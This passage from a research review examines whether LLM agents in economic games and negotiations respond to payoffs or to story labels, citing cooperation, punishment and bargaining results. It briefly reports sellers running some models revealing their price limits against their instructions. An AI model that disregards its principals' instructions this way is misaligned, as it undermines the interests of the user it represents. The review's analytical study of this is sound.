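KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A model that behaves identically under both stories scores 1, and one that always cooperates under one story and never under the other scores 0. A model that cooperates half the time under one story and always under the other scores about 0.69. With more than two stories, the score is based on the two between which the model's behavior differs most.

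The published average robustness is 0.783, and the published rise in cooperation from the business story to the friendship story is 0.307, or about 31 percentage points. The researchers calculated both figures after shrinking every effect by 30% to test whether their conclusion would hold if the effects were weaker. They chose 30% without estimating the size of any error. Without this reduction, the average robustness is about 0.69 and the rise is about 44 percentage points. The reported interval for the published average, 0.774 to 0.790, covers random variation in the counts but not mistakes in reading the charts.

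By this score, GPT-3.5 is the most robust model (0.967) and GPT-4 the least (0.651). GPT-3.5 looks stable partly because its choices depended little on the game (see the previous section), and Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues warn against reading the score as a ranking of skill.

### Stories that leave the numbers out

Five settings is a small sample, and a model can recognize that it is playing a game when the prompt lists payoffs. In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) addressed both problems by having Llama 3.3 70B write thousands of prisoner's dilemma stories with no payoff table. They varied the topic, whether the world was real or imaginary, and whether the characters were allies, enemies or neutral, and generated 100 stories for each combination. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 then chose an action in each story.

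GPT-4o cooperated 72% of the time with allies, 61% with neutral characters and 44% with enemies. Llama cooperated in 75% of stories about twenty-first-century global politics but only 26% of stories about sport. Moving from a real to an imaginary world made almost no difference on average, although there were large shifts in both directions. For example, GPT-4o's cooperation with allies in stories about fifth-century politics dropped from 98% in the real world to 37% in an imaginary one.

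These differences are weak evidence of a label effect because the models never saw the payoffs that were supposed to stay fixed. In the published example, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank choose between strict and flexible loan terms. If both choose strict terms, they achieve moderate success and feel a sense of accomplishment. If only one switches to flexible terms, it gains a short-term boost in reputation or influence. A reader could reasonably think that switching is worse, in which case defecting isn't dominant and the story isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Stories about allies may also imply different consequences from stories about enemies. Some of the variation could therefore be a sensible response to the payoffs that the models inferred.

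In one part of the experiment, Robinson and Burden presented each story twice, changing only whether cooperation was option A or option B. The decision differed between versions in 15% of cases for Llama and Claude and 21% for GPT-4o, and models usually cooperated less when cooperation came second. Since A always came first, the result doesn't show whether the letter or the position was responsible. Ordinary variation between runs would also account for some of the differences.

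### Adding the numbers and removing the story

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same games presented as a story alone, a story with explicit payoffs, and payoffs alone. GPT-5.1 wrote the 1,535 scenarios, which cover six types of game, from entries in a catalogue of AI risks. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. Each of the 15 models tested, the newest from December 2025, played against a copy of itself.

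With stories alone, the two copies reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff in 61% of scenarios. Adding the numbers made their choices more self-interested. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, they reached that outcome 10.6 percentage points less often on average, and reached Nash equilibria 7.7 points more often. The GPT-5 models and a few others accounted for most of the fall in the best combined outcomes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o barely changed.

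The stories already described in words which outcomes were better for each side, and several models understood them well. GPT-5.1 identified the type of game 97% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 91%. Cobben and colleagues conclude that explicit payoffs trigger a more self-interested way of reasoning. The numbers may also have made the payoffs easier to use. If so, an agent that had been trying to follow the payoffs all along would have changed in the same direction.

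Removing the stories had a much larger effect. The table gives the share of prisoner's dilemma games in which both copies cooperated or both defected, with the story alone and then with a bare payoff table whose options were called "Action A" and "Action B".

| Model | Both cooperate: story, bare payoffs | Both defect: story, bare payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98%, 0% | 1%, 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75%, 0% | 9%, 100% |
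| GPT-5.2 | 59%, 0% | 21%, 100% |
| GPT-4o | 79%, 29% | 5%, 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84%, 8% | 6%, 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8%, 0% | 65%, 93% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2%, 0% | 91%, 100% |

Claude Opus 4.5 went from almost always cooperating to always defecting. These reversals are too large to be noise. When the researchers ran 13 of the models five times on a sample of the stories, the answers typically matched the most common one for their scenario 92% of the time.

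Opus appears to follow its own payoffs exactly when tested only with bare payoffs, and to ignore them when tested only with stories. Neither version is neutral, because a bare payoff table resembles a textbook exercise, as the previous section noted, and a story about autonomous weapons involves people whose deaths aren't counted in the two players' payoffs. Removing the story therefore removes a reason to cooperate as well as the labels, so the results differ more than they would if only the labels changed.

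Removing the story doesn't make every model follow payoffs either. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, defected against a copy of itself in every bare prisoner's dilemma, which looks rational. But in a control game where the same choice is best for both players and their interests don't conflict, its success rate fell from 100% with stories to zero with bare payoffs. In the Stag Hunt, both copies almost always took the safe option, and in games that reward matching choices, they matched every time. A model that always picked the same letter would produce similar results if that letter stood for the uncooperative action throughout. The prisoner's dilemma alone can't distinguish that habit from a response to payoffs.

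When given bare payoffs, Opus defected in every prisoner's dilemma, but it cooperated with its copy in 90% of Stag Hunts and made the best choice in every game without conflict. Only the numbers changed between these games, not the words, so the differences in its choices were a response to the payoffs.

Even a plain label like "Action A" gives a player a cue. In the benchmark's Coordination games, two players earn the same good payoff if they choose the same option and a bad one if they don't. The copies matched in about 79% of these games with stories and 97% with bare payoffs. "Action A" is an obvious choice for two players who can't communicate, and arguably more obvious than either of two hospital software standards.

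The order of the options can serve the same purpose. In Coordination games that had both stories and numbers, shuffling the options lowered the success rate by 10.5 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 3 to 6 points, while Qwen3 30B lost 21. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 52%, about what two players choosing at random would achieve. This counts against the models less than order effects usually do, because choosing the first option is a good strategy when both sides are likely to do it. In one printed example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that its counterpart would also choose the option listed first. The drop shows that the models used position as a cue, but in these games following that cue can also be a way of following the payoffs. That would not justify a preference for the first issue in a negotiation over salary and office plants.

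### Dividing money when nobody can refuse

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with another. The other player can't refuse the split, as they could in the ultimatum game, so a dictator who wants only money keeps all of it. According to a review of experiments, human dictators give away about 28% on average.

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, gave the game to eight models, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most were small or already old when the study came out in November 2025. So that no result depended on a single wording, the researchers wrote ten neutral versions of the instruction by hand, and they ran each one ten times. They also varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt, the standing instruction a developer places before the user's message.

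Most models typically chose an equal split in almost every condition. When they didn't, they usually gave away more than half, although Qwen 2.5 7B was more inclined to keep the larger share. Claude and DeepSeek hardly moved from 50/50 whatever the researchers changed. Short system prompts had little effect on most models, but a long one from DeepSeek's product made several more generous.

Gemini was much less consistent. It gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", though both names refer to the same currency. It also tended to give away a larger share when the amount was larger, whereas people tend to give a smaller share.

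The prompt assigned the models no payoffs, so the equal split cannot show that a trained prior overrides payoffs. The models were told that they had $10 and asked how they would divide it, but they were not given the goal of keeping the money. An assistant with nothing to spend $10 on loses nothing by giving half of it away. The experiment therefore shows that most of these models split equally when they have no stated goal. It does not show whether they would still do so when negotiating for a user, which does give them a goal.

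Changing the amount of money can't show whether a model splits it equally because of a trained prior or in response to the payoffs, since an equal split is equally fair with $10 or $10,000. The experimenter would have to change how much the recipient gets for each dollar given away, for example three dollars in one version and fifty cents in another.

### Paying to punish

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) varied the fee for punishing unfairness. One player divides 30 points with another while an observer with 10 points of its own watches. The observer can do nothing or pay a fee to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The split ranged from 15:15 to 20:10 and the fee from 0 to 9 points, which made 60 combinations. The study compared 1,017 people with GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model played 1,017 times, each time with a persona based on one of the human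 participants.

People punished more as the split became less equal. The models' punishment rates instead jumped between 15:15 and 16:14, then stayed high and fairly level up to 20:10. This suggests the models followed a rule that any unequal split deserves punishment, with little weight on how unequal it is.

Sensitivity to the fee for punishing directly measures the payoff effect. Raising the fee from 2 points to 8 changes one number in the prompt and leaves the story, the roles and the split alone. Suppose a player punishes a 16:14 split 90% of the time when punishing is free and 20% of the time when it costs 9 points. The payoff effect over that range is a drop of 70 percentage points. If the player punishes 90% of the time at every fee, the effect is zero. The player doesn't have to be selfish for this measure to work, since someone who cares about fairness may willingly pay to punish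 but should still do so less often as the fee rises.

To compare the groups, the researchers trained a classifier to predict each choice from the split, the fee and the player's emotion ratings, then estimated how much weight the fee carried in the predictions. A negative weight means higher fees discouraged punishment.

| Group | Weight of the fee |
|---|---|
| People | −0.286 |
| o3-mini | −0.229 |
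| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.182 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.091 |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.142 |

All four models were less sensitive to the fee than people were, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more. A taste for fairness doesn't explain GPT-3.5's increase, because the higher fee bought exactly the same punishment. The two models trained to reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, came closest to people.

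The other three models may have responded weakly to the fee even if they took its cost into account. A player who values punishing an unfair split at 12 points should pay a fee of either 2 or 9 points, and so would look indifferent to cost in this experiment. Only a fee above 12 points could reveal that player's limit, and the observers had just 10 points. The stakes also differed, since people earned only a hundredth of a yuan per point and the models earned nothing.

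Before choosing, each player rated how pleasant and how intense its feelings about the split were. When the researchers removed these ratings, people and models punished less, and the drop was larger for GPT-3.5 and both DeepSeek models than for people. Liu and colleagues regard this as causal evidence that models use emotion-like states to make decisions. A simpler explanation is that after writing a strongly negative rating, a model tends to make a choice that fits it.

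Asking for a rating doesn't change any payoff, but it also made choices less sensitive to the fee, which is an interaction in the terms of the earlier regression. The weights in the table come from the version with ratings, so they probably understate how much the models would respond to cost when not asked for ratings.

### From one choice to a negotiation

Refusing a deal in bargaining also costs the refuser whatever they would have gained from it. If a buyer would earn $30 from a deal and walks away because the seller would earn $70, the buyer gives up $30 to punish an unequal split. The punishment study suggests that some models would refuse such a deal about as readily when refusing costs $30 as when it costs $5. But the observers in that study weren't parties to the split and couldn't make a counteroffer. A bargaining experiment can test the prediction by keeping the proposed split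 fixed and changing what the agent would receive without a deal.

The prisoner's dilemma is a poor model of bargaining, although it is the most common game in this research. When both players take its dominant action, they do worse than if they had both cooperated, whereas a negotiator who wants only a good price still has good reason to agree. Battle of the Sexes, which Cobben and colleagues also used, is a closer model. Both players want to choose the same option, but each prefers a different one, much as a buyer and a seller both want a deal but prefer different prices.

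Removing the story had a different effect in Battle of the Sexes, where average agreement across models fell by 23 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with its copy in 68% of games with stories and only 11% with bare payoffs. In the Coordination games, both copies could settle on "Action A" without either giving up a preferred option. In Battle of the Sexes, one of them had to give up its preferred option for the two to agree, and with a single choice and no messages they had no way to decide which. Negotiators can work this out through offers and concessions, so the 11% is weak evidence of how often two copies of Opus would close a deal.

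Later rounds can also change what a choice means. In a one-shot game, conceding is a loss if the other side doesn't concede too. In a negotiation, an early concession may come from habitual agreeableness or be a calculated attempt to get a larger one in return. A tendency towards equal splits could fade once an opponent refuses to move, or it could set the opening offer and affect every offer after it. Researchers can't tell which of these happens from single choices.

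One-shot games can show how much a single message matters. In a further test with six models, Cobben and colleagues told each player in Chicken that the other side intended to give way. The best reply is to hold firm, and the models often did. Because both players were copies of the same model and had been told the same thing, the share of games in which neither gave way rose from 6% to 26%. It rose to 38% when the prompt said that a binding contract required the other side to give way.

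## Multi-issue deals with named issues and with coded ones

An agent that bargains over several issues must decide which to fight for and which to concede. It can work this out from the points each issue is worth to it, or guess from the issues' names. Whether guessing works depends on how the task sets the payoffs, which varies among common tasks.

| Task | What a reader would guess from the names | How the task sets the payoffs |
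|---|---|---|
| Two people divide books, hats and balls | Not much, perhaps that a book is worth more than a ball | At random for each person |
| Two campers divide food, water and firewood | Food and water matter more than firewood | A random order of priority for each camper |
| A landlord and a tenant agree on rent, lease length and subletting | The landlord wants a high rent and little subletting, and the tenant wants the opposite | As a reader would guess, except that both want the longest lease |
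| Six parties argue over a building project | An environmental group cares most about the environment, and a union about jobs | By hand, to fit each party's role |

In the camping task, an agent that always put water first would be right about a third of the time. In the building dispute, an agent could ignore its scores, argue for whatever its party's name suggests, and probably still do fairly well. Names can still influence an agent when payoffs are random, but that influence won't raise its average score.

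### Books, hats and balls

Deal or No Deal is a collection of more than 5,800 negotiations between people hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Two players divide a pool of books, hats and balls. The number of each item and its point value to each player are random, but the whole pool is always worth 10 points to each player. Neither player sees the other's point values. In *Game-theoretic LLM*, Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024) had pairs of agents running the same model play 44 of these games. They chose games in which the two players valued the items similarly, which leaves little room for trade.

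The last column below divides the average total by the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, counting a failed negotiation as zero.

| Players | Negotiations ending in a deal | Combined points per negotiation | Combined points per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 11.1 | 11.6 |
| o1 | 75% | 8.8 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 7.1 | 11.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48% | 5.7 | 11.9 |
| People | 68% | 6.6 | 9.7 |

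Because the points were random, two agents that ignored them would earn a combined 10 on average, whichever items they preferred. The models' deals averaged 11.2 to 11.9, and the best possible average over all 44 cases was 12.5. The names can't explain the gain over 10, so the agents were responding to their payoffs. Opus's average is rough because it closed only 21 deals.

Because the points are random, an analyst could also measure a label effect by checking which item an agent keeps when a book and a hat are worth the same to it. Hua and colleagues report points, fairness and efficiency, but not which items each agent took.

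They also gave three of the models a step-by-step procedure. The agent looks for the division that is best for itself among those where neither side would prefer the other's share. After each refusal, it revises its beliefs about the other side's points. With this procedure, every negotiation ended in a deal, and the average total rose to between 12.1 and 12.3.

We can learn much less from a single good deal than from these averages. In one negotiation that Hua and colleagues print, two copies of Claude 3 Opus follow the procedure to divide two books, three hats and two balls. Alice tells Bob that she values books and hats equally and that balls are worth nothing to her. If that is true, each book and each hat must be worth 2 points to her. Bob says that balls are worth something to him, but less than hats. The only whole-number points that fit are 1 for a book, 2 for a hat and 1 for a ball.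 Alice gets both books and one hat, and Bob gets two hats and both balls. Each earns 6 points, and no other division has a higher total.

If Bob's points had been 0 for a book, 2 for a hat and 2 for a ball, the same deal would have earned Alice 6 and Bob 8. That would again be the highest possible total, and neither would prefer the other's share. Someone who saw only the deal couldn't tell whether Bob valued a ball as much as a hat or half as much.

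The deal would also look the same if the agent playing Alice had ignored its points and preferred books to balls. An experimenter could test this by swapping Alice's point values for books and balls. Bob values the two items equally, so the best deal would then give Alice one hat and both balls. An agent with a fixed preference for books would still ask for the books.

The agents' estimates of each other's points also support the conclusion that they could find nearly the best deal without knowing exactly what the other side wanted. Opus reached the highest average total under the procedure, even though it had wrongly ruled out the other side's true valuation in about a fifth of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept the true valuation among its candidates 95% of the time, but by the researchers' estimate it still had about 2.7 candidates left at the end.

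### A rental agreement

In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024), Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues tested models from 2023, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Each agent advised either a landlord or a tenant and saw only its own payoff table, in which the points rose or fell by one at each step.

| Issue | Range | Landlord's points | Tenant's points |
|---|---|---|---|
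| Monthly rent | $500 to $1,500 | 0 to 10 | 10 to 0 |
| Lease length | 6 to 36 months | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| Subletting | 0 to 10 days a year | 10 to 0 | 0 to 10 |

An agent that had never looked at its payoff table would still know from the issue names alone which terms to seek on rent and subletting. On lease length, both tables give the most points for 36 months, so the two sides want the same thing, even though a reader might expect the tenant to prefer flexibility.

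In games with a single issue on which both sides wanted the same outcome, the agents often failed to settle on it. Two copies of Claude 2 earned 61% of the available points when they reached a deal, which on the lease table corresponds to a lease of about two years when both wanted three. GPT-3.5 earned 78% and GPT-4 earned 99%, although GPT-4 reached a deal in only 58% of these games. Claude 2 may have assumed that landlords and tenants disagree about leases, or it may have tended to meet halfway on any issue. Relabelling the issue would help separate these explanations.

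Games with two issues and different priorities were harder still. If a and b are the two sides' weights on each issue, each set adding up to 1, then the most that each side can earn in an even division of the gains is

½ × the sum, over all issues, of the larger of a and b.

If one side weights two issues at 0.7 and 0.3 and the other side does the reverse, each earns 0.7 when both take the issue they value more, the same 70 points as in the salary example. Splitting both issues in half earns each side 0.5. When two copies of the same model reached a deal on two contested issues with different weights, they averaged between 0.45 and 0.56, so they gained little or nothing from trading.

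To do better, each agent had to work out the other's priorities from messages of at most 64 words. Failing to settle either issue left both with zero. Davidson and colleagues note that differing priorities create opportunities for trade but make it harder to infer what the other side wants. The issue names in the rental games didn't help with this, because an agent could guess from them which way the other side wanted the rent to move, but not how much it cared about rent compared with subletting.

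GPT-4 reached agreement in only 5% of these games. Its low agreement rates may be partly due to the format, since a deal counted only if both agents' private notes listed the same acceptable terms. In early trials, GPT-4 would come close to agreeing on rent, then move towards the midpoint in ever smaller steps. Showing it the current round number raised its agreement rate by almost half, so the researchers also did this in the main experiment.

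GPT-4's overall agreement rate rose from 28% against copies of itself to 42% against other models, while Claude 2's fell from 61% to 50%. Against other models, GPT-3.5 took an average of 61% of the points in deals on a single contested issue, and GPT-4 took 46%. GPT-4 remained the best at finding shared interests, earning 87% of the available points in single-issue deals where both sides wanted the same thing.

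Each model played both landlord and tenant, and the researchers averaged the results, which makes the ranking fairer but hides any habit tied to the role. The two sides' points for rent mirror each other, so a consistent gap between landlords and tenants in the same data would suggest such a habit. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that describing a game differently could change its difficulty even with identical payoffs. They tried settings such as corporate mergers and loan agreements while developing the task, but didn't compare them systematically.

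### Six parties and a building project

In 2024, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced a benchmark based on scoreable games, a format designed for teaching people to negotiate. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark in detail and repeats its main experiments. Six parties, among them an Environmental League and a Local Labour Union, discuss five issues over 24 rounds. Each party has private scores for every option and a minimum total that it can accept. The first party then proposes a final deal, which succeeds if at least five parties can accept it, including two with a veto.

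The original researchers set the scores by hand. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues point out that changing some scores to zero could contradict the preferences that go with each party's role. The names and scores therefore support each other, as in version 1 of the salary example.

The next table gives the share of runs that ended in a successful deal. The GPT-4 figures come from the original study, and the other models had 20 runs per game. The last column shows results for a simple program that reads only the scores. In this program, each party takes the previous proposal and improves it for itself, one issue at a time in random order, until the proposal meets its minimum score.

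| Game | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B | Scores-only program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 81% | 55% | 80% | 85% | 63% |
| Base, rewritten | 86% | 55% | 60% | 95% | not reported |
| Game 1 | 65% | 35% | 25% | 80% | 79% |
| Game 2 | 70% | 15% | 40% | 30% | 68% |
| Game 3 | 86% | 55% | 0% | 80% | 83% |

The program beat GPT-4o mini in all four games where they can be compared, and it didn't use the issue names. So the names aren't needed to find a deal, and GPT-4o mini either used its scores poorly or lost deals in the conversation.

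Some of the original findings held up. Agreement became more common when there were fewer parties or when the parties had lower minimums. It became rarer when every party was told to be greedy, with Qwen2.5-72B's agreement rate falling from 85% to 15%. The effect of lower minimums is weak evidence that agents respond to payoffs, because lowering the minimums makes more deals count as successful even if the agents propose the same ones.

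Other findings did not replicate. Making one of the less powerful parties greedy had lowered GPT-4's success rate from 81% to 57%, but it raised GPT-4o mini's from 55% to 80%. Instructing a party to prevent any deal also had the opposite effect on GPT-4o mini, raising its success rate to 90%. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues could not reproduce the original study's rule-based program, whose description left out how to rank the issues, so they wrote the one in the table. They also traced most of the apparent leaks of private scores to the code, which published an agent's private notes whenever the agent formatted its answer incorrectly.

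They object mainly to using the benchmark to rank models. Mistral-Small did best of the three new models in Game 2 but failed every time in Game 3. GPT-4o mini's success rate in the base game ranged from 5% to 65%, depending on which reasoning steps the prompt requested, such as considering what others want. The stories also varied little. All five games involve construction projects, as did ten more that the researchers generated with the original prompt. Once they removed words such as "project" and "resources", the prompt also produced disputes over military budgets and conference planning.

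The comparison between the base game and its rewritten version is the closest of these to a relabelling. The two versions have identical scores but different background text, and Carrasco Pollo and colleagues do not say whether the names of the issues changed. The success rate rose by 5 points for GPT-4 and 10 for Qwen2.5-72B, stayed the same for GPT-4o mini and fell by 20 for Mistral-Small. Even that fall is only about 1.4 standard errors with 20 runs per version, so it could easily be noise.

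The success rate can also miss a label effect. Of the 720 possible deals in the base game, 55 are acceptable, so rewriting the story could move the agents from one acceptable deal to another that favours different parties without changing the success rate. To detect such a shift, researchers would need to compare the options that each party argued for and obtained.

### Codes printed beside the names

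*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) labels its issues and options with both codes and names. Five parties negotiate over five issues with four options each, and a deal needs the support of four parties. In the printed example, the agent represents SkyDrop Logistics, a delivery company that wants a permit programme for kerbside freight hubs in Chicago.

| Code | Issue name | Most points available to SkyDrop |
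|---|---|---|
| I1 | Community Access | 10 |
| I2 | Workforce Transition | 26 |
| I3 | Deployment Footprint | 10 |
| I4 | Environmental and Noise Controls | 44 |
| I5 | Operating Economics | 10 |

The prompt also keeps the parties' names, a sentence explaining each issue, a description of every option and a statement of SkyDrop's commercial goals. SkyDrop's points favour environmental controls by a wide margin, though a reader would probably guess that a delivery company cares most about Operating Economics, which covers fees, revenue and risk. The example therefore resembles version 2 of the salary negotiation, where the name and the points conflict.

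The option descriptions are much less informative. "Performance benchmarks with defined trigger points" appears under three issues, where it is worth 10, 2 and 1 to SkyDrop, so an agent would learn almost nothing about its payoffs from that phrase alone.

Each agent receives its own scores as numbers and a prose summary that names its top priority. It learns about the other parties' likely concerns only in prose. Sarker and colleagues did not compare the effects of numbers and prose. The summary probably weakens any label effect, since an agent that has just read that environmental controls are its top priority has little reason to guess its priorities from the company's name.

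The study is mainly about trust. The same five parties negotiate 20 times in a row, and one of them, the saboteur, secretly benefits if they reach no deal. After each negotiation, the agents score how much they trust one another and carry those scores into the next. By the fifth negotiation, agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash or Grok 4.1 Fast gave the saboteur the lowest trust score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments in the main set of scenarios.

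Trust scores alone did not raise agreement by a statistically significant amount. With explicit advice on using them, Grok's agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points, from 45.5% to 68.5%, in a second set of scenarios with fewer hard bargainers. Gemini gained less, even though its trust scores were often more accurate. To check whether the advice itself mattered, the researchers gave Grok the advice along with trust scores it had formed without the advice. In the second set, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points over the runs without advice.

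Many of the failures came from honest parties refusing deals that would have left them better off. Without trust scores, the hard bargainers in the main set rejected 72% of such proposals when running Gemini and 81% when running Grok. This isn't evidence of a trained prior, because they were prompted to reject packages only slightly better than no deal.

A preliminary test bears more directly on whether agents use their payoffs. Sarker and colleagues ran two of the models with and without extended reasoning and counted the deals in which a party accepted less than its disagreement payoff.

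| Model | Negotiations ending in a deal | Share of deals with a losing acceptance | Negotiations ending in a deal without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini, without reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% | 81.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% | 36% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 41.5% | 0% | 41.5% |

Both models reached agreement more often without reasoning, but about two-thirds of GPT-5.4 Mini's deals left at least one party worse off than if it had refused. The names and payoffs were the same in both conditions, so reasoning changed how well the agents used their points. Without it, they may have fallen back on a habit of agreeing or added up the five scores incorrectly. A comprehension check could help distinguish these explanations.

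The second set of scenarios kept the names and options of the first and changed little besides the scores that set the parties' payoffs. However, one of the two hard bargainers also became an ordinary negotiator, and Sarker and colleagues warn that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either change.

The prompt already includes the codes, so a test of the issue names would be easy to add. An experimenter could delete "Operating Economics" and the other names and keep I1 to I5 and their scores. The prose about the other parties' concerns would have to stay, with codes in place of names, because the names also help an agent guess what those parties want. An agent that follows its scores should press for I4 in both versions. If it gave up environmental controls for better operating terms only when it could see the names, the names would be the cause of that trade.

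## Price and contract bargaining with the words taken away

Two agents haggling over a single price have no issue names to mislead them, but the task still contains a lot of text. The prompt calls one agent the seller, describes the goods and may mention that somebody is in a hurry. The agents then argue in messages. Researchers can delete much of this text, keep the numbers and see whether the deals change.

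### Meeting in the middle

Early price experiments suggested that agents may habitually let the opening offer influence the final price. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, built a test platform called NegotiationArena and had GPT-4 play both sides of a sale in an invented currency, the ZUP. The seller's cost varied from game to game between 20 and 40 ZUP and the buyer's valuation between 60 and 80, and neither agent knew the other's figure. The seller always made the first offer. Over 100 games, the rank correlation between that offer and the final price was 0.716, where 1 would mean that a higher opening offer always came with a higher final price.

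Anchoring could produce this correlation, but so could the payoffs. A seller whose cost is 40 has reason to open higher than one whose cost is 20, and it loses money if it closes below 40. To isolate the anchor, an experimenter would have to hold both sides' limits fixed and dictate the first offer.

The offers in between are more revealing. Each new proposal tended to follow the average of the two before it, which Bianchi and colleagues call splitting the difference. Suppose the seller asks for 60 and the buyer offers 40. Two agents that always split the difference would continue with 50, 45, 47.5 and 46.25, and would close in on 46.7. If the first two offers are p1 and p2, the price approaches

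(p1 + 2·p2) / 3.

This formula includes neither the cost nor the valuation. Two agents following it could produce a strong link between first offer and final price while ignoring their payoffs after the opening exchange. The formula also gives the second offer twice the weight of the first, which helps the agent that makes the second offer. In a separate round of games among four models, with the cost fixed at 40 and the valuation at 60, most pairings settled below the midpoint of 50. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that buyers had more room for clever tactics, but mechanical splitting could also explain the buyers' advantage.

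Bianchi and colleagues found their best evidence of a habit in games where the buyer valued the item at about ten times the seller's cost. If the buyer values the item at 300 and the seller asks for 60, accepting at once earns the buyer 240, and a lower counteroffer might earn more. A buyer that goes halfway between the asking price and its own valuation offers 180, which is 120 more than the seller asked for. GPT-4 made a counteroffer above the asking price in 41% of these games, compared with 11% when its valuation was ordinary. Telling it to be self-interested made no significant difference. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 assumed it had to meet the seller in the middle.

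GPT-4 made higher offers when the valuation was higher, so it did respond to its payoffs here, but this cost the buyer money. An experimenter who checks only whether behaviour changes with the payoffs would count the result as a success.

GPT-4's play in the ultimatum game suggests that it had memorised a rule. In the standard version, it accepted almost any positive share, as a responder who wants only money should, and it sometimes named the game in its private reasoning. The researchers then added a round at the start. This left the responder's final decision unchanged, but GPT-4 now became more likely to refuse as its share got smaller. Testing only the standard version would have made GPT-4 seem to respond to payoffs.

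### The same house with and without conversation

People also bargain differently when they can't talk. Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues (2023), in *Language of Bargaining*, paired volunteers as the buyer and seller of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer's limit was $235,000 and the seller's was $225,000. Each volunteer's bonus depended on the price, and neither got a bonus if they failed to agree. Everyone bargained twice with different partners, once by typing only numbers and once by talking over an audio call.

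| | Numbers only | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations | 230 | 178 |
| Ended in a deal | 90.0% | 97.2% |
| Average price | $229,900 | $229,800 |
| Standard deviation of price | $10,400 | $3,100 |
| New offers per negotiation | 17.9 | 6.1 |
| Minutes | 9.5 | 6.5 |

Talking left the average price unchanged but brought individual prices much closer to it. The numbers-only prices had a standard deviation above $5,000, which is impossible if every price lies inside the $10,000-wide bargaining range. Some of those deals must therefore have fallen outside the range, with the buyer paying too much or the seller accepting too little.

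*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) had four small OpenAI models bargain over the same house. Each model bargained with a copy of itself 100 times in writing and 100 times with numbers alone. The table gives the median prices, with the human data taken from the earlier study.

| | With messages | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $228,500 | $228,000 |
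| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |

Removing the messages changed no model's median price by more than $500. The agents could bluff in conversation, and o4-mini invented an alternative offer in 7% of cases, but such tactics can't have affected the typical price much.

The payoffs don't support Shah and colleagues' conclusions that models aim at a fixed point whatever their role and that buyers who open at $225,000 fail to assert the value of their position. The seller's limit is $225,000, so a deal at that price gives the buyer the entire $10,000 surplus. A buyer that opens and closes there has done as well as possible. The matching results for buyers and sellers also aren't evidence that models ignore their role, because both agents were copies of one model and each deal had only one price.

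The sellers' behaviour is harder to explain than the buyers'. Sellers running three of the models often revealed their limits early in the conversation, against their instructions, and a seller that admits it would take $225,000 is unlikely to get more. This could be a trained habit of answering openly, although the experiment didn't test that. The buyer prompts printed in the paper are from a later part of the study and set a "target price" of $225,000. If the main experiment used the same target, the buyers' fixed point came from the prompt.

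People's preference for $230,000 also has a simpler explanation than the mutual understanding Shah and colleagues see in it. The house has 1,846 square feet, and the market information lists three nearby sales, at $213,300 for 1,715 square feet, $233,600 for 1,875 and $239,600 for 1,920. All three sold for between $124 and $125 per square foot, which values this house at about $230,000. People who calculated this could settle at the midpoint of the bargaining range without knowing anything about the other side's limit.

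### Two measures of concession

A final price doesn't show how the two sides reached it, so Shah and colleagues also fitted a curve to each side's offers:

y(x) = d + b·tanh(a·x − c).

Here x is the turn and y is the offer. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly at the end. A buyer with d = $225,000 and b = $5,000 therefore raises its offer from about $220,000 to about $230,000. A larger a makes the increase more sudden, and c sets when it happens.

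The first measure, burstiness, is the speed of concession at its fastest. The curve's steepest slope is |a| × b, and burstiness is the same product after the researchers rescale a and b to lie between 0 and 1 across all negotiations. The second is the Concession-Rigidity Index, or CRI:

CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|a|·T),

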